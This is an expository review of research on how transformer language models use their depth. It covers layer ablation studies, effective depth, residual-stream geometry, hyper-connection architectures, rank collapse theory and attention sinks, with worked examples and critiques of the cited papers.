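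Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with between 12 and 48 layers. They either deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers kept more.

The first layer was an exception. Deleting it or swapping it with the second made the models spread their predictions over so many tokens that the output was useless. Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, as in GPT-J, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but little in GPT-2.

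Deleting and swapping test different things. Suppose two neighbouring layers compute the updates *f* and *g*. In the normal order and in the swapped order, they turn the residual stream *h* into

$$h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))$$

The two results agree if neither layer depends on what the other writes. Deleting the second layer removes *g*, which is harmless only if *g* was unnecessary. In the middle of the network, swapping did less damage than deleting, so many neighbouring layers seem to make useful additions that depend little on each other.

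Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections let training form many shallow sub-networks whose outputs add up, so losing one does limited harm. GPT-2 was more robust to layer deletion than Pythia. They suggest this is because GPT-2's training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and because its layers have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

### Four proposed stages

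From these tests and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that a model processes text in four stages.

In the first stage, detokenization, the earliest layers join tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of "Pietro Mennea" or the two words of "Beats Music". These layers direct a larger share of their attention to the previous five positions than later layers do.

Feature engineering comes next and lasts until about the middle of the network. These layers build features that might be useful for later predictions, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the place and time it refers to. Probes for such features improve much in these layers, but the logit lens shows hardly any progress towards the final prediction.

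In the third stage, prediction ensembling, the model turns features into candidates for the next token. Feed-forward layers contribute more relative to attention than in earlier stages, and prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a set of tokens, become common. Many of these neurons promote the same prediction, which would explain why deleting one layer rarely changes the result.

The last stage is residual sharpening. Suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a set of tokens, outnumber prediction neurons at the end of the network. Lad and colleagues think the suppression neurons remove features that would only add noise to the prediction.

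Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and several stages can overlap. The measurements are averages over many tokens, which could hide differences in how the model processes, for example, a name in a factual prompt and a comma. Much of the support for the second stage comes from earlier papers on particular features. The measure of local attention is also ambiguous, because a falling share of attention to the five preceding tokens may only mean that later layers attend to more distant ones.

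### The second half of a 70-billion-parameter model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, raised that objection and tested larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They wanted to know whether the extra layers in deeper models, which generally score higher on benchmarks, carry out new steps or divide the same steps more finely. Most of their experiments used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it unusually sensitive to losing layers.

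The length of each layer's update, relative to the length of the residual stream it was added to, was steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. An update with a positive cosine similarity to the stream strengthens what is already there, one with a negative similarity erases something, and one with a similarity near zero writes something new. After a brief early phase of strengthening, the updates mostly erased through the first half of the layers and mostly strengthened from the middle onwards. Csordás and colleagues point out that this reading is rough, because an update that erases one feature and writes another shows up only as erasure.

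A stronger test is to skip layer *s* and see how much the update of a later layer *l* changes:

$$\text{change}(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

Here *uₗ* is the update in the normal run and *ūₗ* is the update in the run without layer *s*. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's output about as strongly. The late layers therefore matter to the prediction, but they seem to work on it mostly independently of each other.

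In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The effect must shrink somewhat with depth, because what layer 75 writes at one position can reach later positions only through the five attention layers above it. But it had almost disappeared around the middle, where about 40 attention layers remain. Most of what the late layers write at a position seems to serve the prediction at that position. The logit lens results are consistent with this, since the readings began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

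Each of these values is the largest change across all positions and prompts. Csordás and colleagues used maxima because a late layer might matter only on the rare occasions when a problem needs it. This strengthens the negative result, since a small maximum means the effect was small everywhere they looked, but it weakens comparisons among the early layers, where one unusual position can produce a high value. Ten word problems of a single kind also may not include those rare cases. The main results appear in other Llama and Qwen models too, so they are unlikely to be specific to one network.

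### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem step by step within one run, later steps should happen in later layers. For 5 + 7 − 3, it would first need the 5 and the 7, and would still need the 3 some layers later. Csordás and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the vector at one position, after a given layer, with an average vector that carries no specific content. If the answer doesn't change, the model has already finished using the information at that position. In their arithmetic example, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, and none mattered longer than the others. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but replacing vectors in the second half of the network again had little effect.

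They also reduced the results to a single number, the depth score, which is the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect *eₗ* on later positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If layers 10 and 20 each have an effect of 1 and layer 60 has an effect of 0.5, the score, which is the average layer number weighted by effect, is 24. If a harder problem raised the effect of layer 60 to 1, the score would rise to 30. Csordás and colleagues found no such rise with harder maths problems or with MQuAKE questions that had more hops. Layer-order inversion, where the answer to a longer question becomes readable before the intermediate answers, also fits poorly with the idea that each successive hop is computed in a later layer.

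The test used only 20 examples per level, so it could have missed a modest trend. It also measured only effects on later positions. If the model resolves the second hop at the last position of the question and immediately uses the result to predict the next token, the layers that do this don't raise the score.

A further experiment suggests that the pattern isn't built into transformers. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on maths problems and repeated the replacement test on four examples. In all these models, later steps did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger in a model that reuses the same weights in successive layers, and stronger still when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on maths mostly didn't produce the effect. The training objective may be part of the cause,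 since a model trained on general text has to predict many words that no amount of calculation could determine.

To find out what extra depth adds, Csordás and colleagues compared two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map that predicted the large model's vector from the small one's. The predictions were most accurate for layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of the small model and layer 24 of the large one. They concluded that the large model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

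This shows that the two models do similar things in a similar order. It is weaker evidence that the large model does nothing new, because the error depends on the whole vector and would hardly change if a new feature added little to the vector's length. The linearity score has the same weakness.

### Effective depth in larger models and reasoning models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. With one measure, they located this point where the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the updates to it turns from negative to positive. Two other measures use the logit lens.

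They also included versions of each model that DeepSeek had retrained on long worked solutions to reason at length before answering. The table gives effective depth by the cosine measure, as a share of all layers. The first number in each cell is for the original model and the second is for the reasoning version.

| Size | Layers | Everyday language (HellaSwag) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Contest maths (AIME 2024) |
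|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays about the same regardless of model size, training or task. The reasoning versions are the best support for this, since they differ little from the originals apart from one odd value in the 7B row. Their better answers probably come from writing out more steps. However, these models learned from another model's solutions, so the result may not hold for models that learn long reasoning through reinforcement learning.

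The claim about size is less secure. The 32B model has the highest share in every column, and the logit-lens measures also rise mildly with size. Those measures also place the change much later. One defines effective depth as the first layer at which the logit lens's top five tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3, which happened 86 to 97% of the way through the network. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable. The other measure places the transition for the 1.5B reasoning model at layer 1 on grade-school maths, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Whether a model uses only 60% of its layers therefore depends heavily on the definition of use.

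### A peak before the last layers

The final layers may lose some information about the correct next token. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) fine-tuned four models, each on a specific task, and estimated the mutual information between the vector at the last position and the embedding of the correct next token. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimate rose through the network, peaked before the last few layers and then fell.

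In one task, GPT-2 Small had to continue a number sequence that rises in equal steps and wraps around at a fixed limit, with random numbers mixed in. The training sequences had a limit of 13, and some test sequences had other limits. Chang and colleagues read off the model's answer after each of its 12 layers.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, same limit as in training | Accuracy, other limits |
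|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

Chang and colleagues take this to mean that the upper-middle layers hold what generalises and the last layers specialise in the training data. The accuracies give this some support, because after layer 10 performance fell by seven points on other limits and rose by forty on the familiar one.

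The information estimate collapses at layer 12, but most of the information must still be there. To choose the right one of 13 equally common values 93% of the time, the output layer needs a vector that contains about 3 of the 3.7 bits required to specify the value. The estimate is based on how similar the vectors for different inputs are, so it can fall towards zero if all the vectors in the last layer point in nearly the same direction, even though small differences still identify the answer. The accuracies are therefore better evidence of a change in the last layers than the information curve is.

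### Small updates with large effects

Researchers who want to shrink a model often score each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors. They remove the lowest-scoring layers because these change the vector least. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, showed that this score can be badly misleading.

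Researchers have proved that for any set of distinct inputs, there is a transformer that answers every one correctly but gets every one wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer's score can be arbitrarily small, so later layers have to amplify the small change it makes. For example, a layer whose update is perpendicular to the residual stream and a hundredth of its length scores only 0.00005, but the update can still activate a later neuron that has a large weight in that direction. The other layers can score higher by making large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

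Something similar happens in trained models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, had a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues compared the score with the actual loss of accuracy for 28 middle layers in three models. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (−0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact ranking is hard, and a random order of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, but the score's rank was substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases.

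The importance of a layer also depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on one set of maths problems and by about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the same maths problems by about 25%.

The objection doesn't apply directly to Csordás and colleagues or to Hu and colleagues, who compared the residual stream with a layer's update rather than its output, and who also measured the effects of skipping layers. But the objection does mean that short updates in late layers don't prove that those layers are unimportant, and in Llama 3.1 70B they did turn out to matter for the output.

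### Content that a model could put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported another way to see which content is available at which depth. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* improves on the logit lens. The new method, the Jacobian lens, first translates a vector into the final layer's format with a matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h^\ell)\big)$$

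The derivative measures how a small change at layer *ℓ* and position *t* affects the final vector at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. The method gives a ranked list of words that the vector at layer *ℓ* would tend to make the model produce, now or later in the text. Replacing *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

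In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. In the layers after that, words for abstract concepts appeared, including some found in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token. In one test, the researchers asked the model to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. As it wrote the word "crookedly", the readings across successive layers went from "arithmetic" to "nine", then to "seven", and finally to the rest of the word.

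In this example the intermediate result appeared at an earlier layer than the answer, as one would expect if the model had worked through the steps in order. However, content doesn't always become readable in the order a model computes it. In the arithmetic example in Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, later steps used no more depth than earlier ones, but these are single examples from different models.

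The researchers also changed this content. They asked the model to think of a sport, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, it answered "Rugby". To find out how much of a concept's representation the lens captures, they split each concept's vector into a part made up of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

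The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a small workspace makes selected content available to many separate processes in the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the idea by contrasting planning where to go shopping, which people can describe, with adjusting their posture, which they do without noticing. The researchers don't claim that transformers reproduce the whole arrangement, since transformers lack recurrent loops and clearly separate processes competing for access.

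The first third of the network may still hold content where the lens gives noisy readings, because the lens can't show content that isn't yet in a form the model can output as words. It also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token.

### Why late updates change so little

One cause of small late updates is simple geometry. Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to everything before it, and leave out the embedding. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of the stream after *n* updates, and the angle by which the *n*th one turns it, are

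$$\lVert h_n\rVert = \sqrt{n}, \qquad \tan\theta_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The second update turns the stream by 45 degrees. Before the hundredth, the stream has length √99, or about 9.95, so that update turns it by just under 6 degrees. Normalisation rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so an update affects the next layer almost entirely through this change of direction.

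Training could compensate by making later updates longer. If each update were 0.3 times as long as the current stream, so that every update turned the stream by the same amount, the stream would grow more than 70-fold over 100 updates. Csordás and colleagues point out that most training methods include weight decay, which discourages such growth by penalizing large weights.

Geometry can't fully explain the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues found, because the formula predicts a slow decline. Llama 3.1 70B makes 160 updates, two per layer, and around the middle the formula gives 0.113 for one update and 0.112 for the next.

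### More than one stream

The growth of the stream also makes early content harder to find. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this dilution in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, because each early update becomes a smaller share of the running total. Simple addition has advantages, including protection against rank collapse, in which the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector. But several recent models have replaced it, so they don't fit the description of a single stream to which every layer adds its output with a fixed weight of one.

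Hyper-connections keep several streams at each position. Let the rows of *X*<sub>l</sub> be the *n* streams before layer *l*, where "layer" here means a single attention or feed-forward layer *F*<sub>l</sub>. The update rule is

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + H^{\text{post}}_l\, F_l\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

The weights *H*<sup>pre</sup> combine the streams into one input vector, *H*<sup>post</sup> sets how much of the output each stream receives, and the *n* × *n* matrix *H*<sup>res</sup> mixes the streams. With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary residual connection. With two streams, a layer could read only from the first and write only to the second, so its output would not change the stream it read from.

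Repeated multiplication by an unrestricted *H*<sup>res</sup> can make the streams grow or shrink out of control. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) therefore require every entry of this matrix to be at least zero and every row and column to sum to one. The model computes positive numbers from the current streams, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until each sums to approximately one.

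Because the columns add up to one, mixing never changes the sum of the streams. Each update is still added to that sum, with a weight that depends on the prompt. But mixing can shrink the differences between streams. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% of the other's, the difference between them shrinks to 80% of its previous size at each step, and to about 11% of its original size after ten. A model that needs to keep content separate over many steps must learn mixing matrices close to the identity.

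Attention Residuals do away with the running total. Each layer chooses from the outputs of all earlier layers at the same position, in the way that an attention head chooses between positions:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(w_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

Here *v₀* is the embedding, *vᵢ* is the output of layer *i*, and *w*<sub>l</sub> is a learned query for layer *l*. Suppose a layer receives 99 earlier vectors. Plain addition gives them all the same weight. With this method, a vector that scores 5 points higher than each of the others gets about 60% of the weight, however early the model computed it. A version that uses fewer resources adds up the outputs within each block of layers and assigns weights to the resulting sums.

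According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC and Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, both at the scale of a trillion parameters. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters, 53 layers and four streams, which uses a modified mHC. The original mHC allows a layer's output to enter a stream with a weight of up to 2. At this depth, repeated amplification produced a growing number of extreme values, so the company gradually lowered the maximum weight to 1 during training.

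These designs train more efficiently. Qin and colleagues report that mHC reached the same prediction loss as a standard model with 1.30 times less compute, Attention Residuals with 1.35 times less, and their own extension, which gives each layer several such choices at once, with 1.58 times less. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these designs as ways to write to and read from a memory. Its own design, which adds a separate memory matrix to the ordinary stream, predicted text better than standard, mHC and Attention Residuals models at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These gains suggest that plain addition limits standard models, but they don't show that the new models carry out longer chains of steps, because a lower loss could also come from finer adjustments to each prediction.

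Tracing content through the new designs involves another set of weights that depend on the prompt. A layer's contribution to the output of an mHC model is its update multiplied by all the later mixing matrices. Researchers can trace this contribution by holding the matrices fixed for a single prompt, as they do with attention patterns, and the same limits apply.

### What separate streams carry

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3, to find out whether the streams hold different content. At one layer at a time, they set two streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one of the two and calculated how much of the damage this undid:

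$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{one stream restored})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{both streams at zero})}$$

They held the mixing weights at the values from the normal run. The table gives the average recovery over all layers.

| Stream left at zero | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| 1 | 84% | – | 81% | 82% |
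| 2 | 81% | 58% | – | 72% |
| 3 | 71% | 67% | 73% | – |

Restoring any one stream undid more than half of the damage, and Peng and colleagues found no pair in which the model needed both streams to recover. They describe streams 0 and 2 as redundant because either can largely replace the other. Restoring stream 3 alone undid 82% of the damage, compared with 67% for stream 1. These two streams looked much alike by a standard measure of similarity, so similar vectors aren't necessarily equally useful.

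Recovery can be high even without shared content, because if the stream left at zero held nothing useful, restoring the other would undo all the damage. Stream 1 may partly fit this case, since leaving it out did the least harm in every pairing. Equal recovery in both directions is better evidence of shared content. But streams 2 and 3 also show it, at 73% and 72%, so these averages don't clearly distinguish the pair that Peng and colleagues single out.

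The size of the recovery is also hard to interpret. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance. If two streams hold identical content and their effects add, losing both causes twice the disturbance and four times the divergence of losing one, so restoring either would remove 75% of the divergence. Recovery of around 75% can therefore mean that both streams contribute to the output, not that one is a spare copy. The disturbances here were probably too large for this rule to hold exactly. The model also passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the experiment couldn't trace individual facts through the streams.

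Training strongly influences whether streams differ. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added two or four streams to an existing model that encodes text for search. When all the streams served the same two training goals, matching exact words and matching meaning, they stayed highly similar from the first layer to the last, perhaps partly because they started out identical. When half of the streams served one goal and half the other, the two groups diverged only in the final layers. Search results improved, and the improvement remained when Agarwal and colleagues switched off mixing between the streams, so it came from what each layer read from the streams and wrote to them.

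## How much of the prompt survives repeated mixing?

An attention head copies a weighted average of vectors. Repeatedly averaging vectors makes them more alike, and a transformer does this in every layer. If nothing counteracted this, the vectors at "Beats" and "Music" would eventually become the same, and later layers couldn't distinguish the two words.

### Two tokens over ten layers

Suppose "Beats Music" is the whole prompt. Each layer has one head whose *W*<sub>OV</sub> leaves vectors unchanged, and there are no feed-forward layers or normalisation. "Beats" can attend only to itself, while "Music" splits its attention equally between itself and "Beats". Without residual connections, each layer replaces the vector at "Music" with

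$$x_2' = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The share that comes from "Music" halves in every layer. After ten layers it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the rest comes from "Beats".

With residual connections, the layer adds this average to the vector that is already there:

$$x_2' = x_2 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2$$

The vector at "Beats" doubles at the same time. The share of "Music" in its own vector now falls by only a quarter per layer, and after ten layers it is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Residual connections slow the loss in this example but don't stop it. A trained head can preserve more of the original content by writing what it copies into a different part of the residual stream, where the two don't overlap.

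### The rank-collapse theorem

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that the vectors can converge much faster than this. Their theorem is about networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections, feed-forward layers or a causal mask. Let *X* hold the vectors, one row per token. The part of *X* that distinguishes the tokens is

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^{\top}$$

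where *x* is the single vector that best approximates all the rows and **1** is a column of ones. If res(*X*) is zero, all rows are the same. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives rank collapse its name. After *L* layers with *H* heads each,

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{L})\rVert \;\leq\; \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{0})\rVert^{3^L}$$

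Here *β* is an upper limit on the size of each head's weights, and the double bars denote a matrix's size, measured by its largest row and column sums.

For a single layer, if *c* is the fraction in brackets and *r* is the size of the differences entering the layer, the differences leaving it are at most *cr*³. With *c* = 0.5 and *r* starting at 1, this bound is 0.5 after one layer, 0.06 after two, 0.0001 after three and less than 10⁻¹¹ after four. If *r* starts at 2, the bound is 4 after one layer and keeps growing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues state the condition for collapse as 4*βH* < √*d*<sub>head</sub>, for inputs whose differences are already small, but they also observed collapse well outside these conditions.

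The cube comes from the softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same amount is added to all of a query's scores. When the vectors are nearly alike, every position computes nearly the same attention weights. The remaining variation in the weights between positions depends on a small difference between queries times a small difference between keys. The head then applies these weights to values that also differ only slightly, which adds the third small factor.

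This argument doesn't hold with a causal mask. "Beats" attends only to itself, while "Music" attends to both tokens, so their attention weights can't become the same. The differences in the two-token example therefore only halve per layer.

To test the theorem, Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The vectors in all three rapidly became alike. The feed-forward layers didn't seem to help, but the researchers caution that removing residual connections gives those layers inputs they weren't trained on.

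Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then separately tested paths through different numbers of heads. Single-head paths reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that transformers behave like collections of shallow networks. That is too strong if it means that shallow networks could do the same work, because a head in layer 5 uses attention weights that depend on the layers before it.

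### What residual connections change

For networks with residual connections, Dong and colleagues proved only that infinitely many choices of weights avoid collapse. Their example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention adds nothing. Collapse therefore isn't inevitable, but the example is little evidence that realistic weights avoid it.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated what happens with random weights, before training begins. They assumed that every token attends equally to all tokens, that the feed-forward layers are linear and that there is no normalisation. Each attention layer then adds the same vector to every token, a random transformation of the tokens' average. This doesn't change the differences between tokens, but it doubles the expected squared length of what they have in common. The feed-forward layers enlarge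 both parts equally. Their formulas therefore imply

$$\frac{\text{differences after } L \text{ layers}}{\text{common part after } L \text{ layers}} = \frac{1}{(1+\alpha^2)^L}\cdot\frac{\text{differences at the start}}{\text{common part at the start}}$$

with both parts measured by squared length. The factor *α* multiplies the attention output before the layer adds it, and in a standard transformer it is 1.

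Suppose many tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.1, so that the ratio of what differs between them to what they share is nine to one. With *α* = 1, ten layers raise the similarity to 0.99. If *α*² is instead 1 divided by the number of layers, ten layers raise it only to 0.22, and the ratio falls by a factor of at most about 2.7 at any depth.

This qualifies the claim that residual connections prevent rank collapse. At any finite depth the vectors remain different, but they can become almost parallel. This also affects training, because if all the values are the same, their average is the same whatever the attention weights are, and the query and key matrices get no signal about where to attend. In translation models that Noci and colleagues trained, the tokens were more closely aligned at the start of training in deeper models, unless the attention and feed-forward outputs were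 scaled down.

The calculation doesn't describe trained weights, and it probably overstates the problem for pre-norm models even before training. Their layers read a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the updates don't grow along with the stream, and the common part can't keep doubling.

Cirrincione makes the stronger claim that residual connections raise the rank for almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. As worded, the theorem establishes very little, because inputs below maximum rank make up a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, and a statement about almost every input can ignore all of them. The claim is also false in the most important case, where all the vectors are identical. Attention adds the same update to each of them, so they stay identical.

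### Feed-forward layers and normalisation

In the bound by Dong and colleagues, a feed-forward layer multiplies *c* by *λ*, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. A large *λ* weakens the guarantee of collapse but doesn't ensure that the tokens stay apart. Because the layer processes each position separately, identical vectors produce identical outputs, so the layer can magnify a small difference but can't recreate one that is gone.

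Researchers disagree about whether normalisation affects the collapse. Dong and colleagues say it plays no role, but they treat it as rescaling each feature by one number for all tokens, whereas layer normalisation rescales each token's vector by its own number. Cirrincione uses the correct per-token scaling and proves that, apart from exceptional cases, normalisation preserves the affine rank, the number of independent directions in which the tokens differ from each other. Cirrincione also summarises work by Wu and colleagues, who found that attention with normalisation still collapses for some value matrices, but that normalisation can slow the collapse when a mask limits attention.

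These results are compatible because rank and distance are different properties. For example, the vectors (10, 11, 9) and (10, 9, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Layer normalisation subtracts 10 from every entry, leaving (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), which point in opposite directions. The affine rank is 1 before and after, but the tokens have become much easier to tell apart. The opposite can also happen. In one of the exceptional cases, two vectors that differ only in length become identical because normalisation gives them the same length.

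### Tokens as interacting particles

Another group of papers asks what the vectors converge to. A residual update moves a vector a short distance from where it was, so one can treat layers as moments in time and tokens as particles that pull on each other. In one such model, which keeps every vector at length 1 as a stand-in for normalisation, particle *i* moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot x_m)}$$

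*Pᵢ* removes the part of the pull that would change the particle's length. In this model *β* sets how sharply attention focuses on similar tokens.

Geshkovski and colleagues developed this approach in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), where tokens gather at the corners of a polytope or on certain planes, depending on the weights. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), they report that tokens on a sphere converge to a single cluster for any *β* if the vectors have at least three dimensions. They also prove that convergence is exponentially fast if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) lists related results, including one for heads that attend only to their top-scoring tokens. It also notes the connection to models of how birds flock and opinions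 form.

Sharper attention (a larger *β*) can greatly slow the particles' convergence, as an example with two particles shows. If they start at right angles and *β* is 0, each gives half its attention to the other. The angle *θ* between them then shrinks at a rate of sin *θ*, from 90 degrees to about 0.005 degrees after ten units of time. With *β* = 5, each particle at first gives the other less than 1% of its attention. The angle is still about 78 degrees after ten units, but falls below 2 degrees after twenty.

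Tokens can stay apart for a long time before they merge. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, found three phases in a model with many tokens and no causal mask. The tokens first collapse quickly onto a low-dimensional space, then form clusters there, and finally the clusters merge one after another. A network with a fixed number of layers may stop long before the last phase, in which case a theorem about the final state doesn't describe its output.

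Tokens still cluster under a causal mask. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proved convergence for masked attention under much weaker assumptions than the corresponding results for unmasked attention. It also describes long-lasting intermediate clusters. But the mask changes which token the others move toward. In the two-token example, the vector at "Music" approaches the one at "Beats", which receives nothing from "Music".

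These models usually leave out feed-forward layers and use the same weights in every layer. They show how attention alone would move the tokens, but a trained transformer can use different weights in each layer to separate them again.

### Attention sinks

A head can reduce mixing by giving most of its attention to a token with almost no content. Add such a token at the start of the two-token example, with a value of zero, and let it take 80% of each token's attention. "Beats" gives its remaining 20% to itself, and "Music" splits its 20% equally between the two words. With residual connections, the vector at "Music" becomes

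$$x_2' = 0.1\,x_1 + 1.1\,x_2$$

The weights add up to 1.2, so after ten layers the share of "Music" in its own vector is (1.1/1.2)¹⁰, or 42%. Without the attention sink it was 5.6%.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn sinks to avoid mixing tokens too much. In many models the sink is a marker that opens every text. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the researchers changed one word in a prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further when they left out the opening marker, and heads also divided their attention more evenly.

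Leaving out the marker may have disrupted Gemma in other ways too. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always first, removing it nearly eliminated the sink and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could therefore be due to the model no longer working properly.

One head in Gemma's first layer shows how a sink can work as an off switch. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest of those measured, so the head adds very little.

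Barbero and colleagues predicted that larger models would have more sinks, because more layers and heads mean more mixing. They counted the heads in Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

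The trend fits the prediction, but it rests on three models. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. Sinks formed at the first position even when training included no fixed opening marker.

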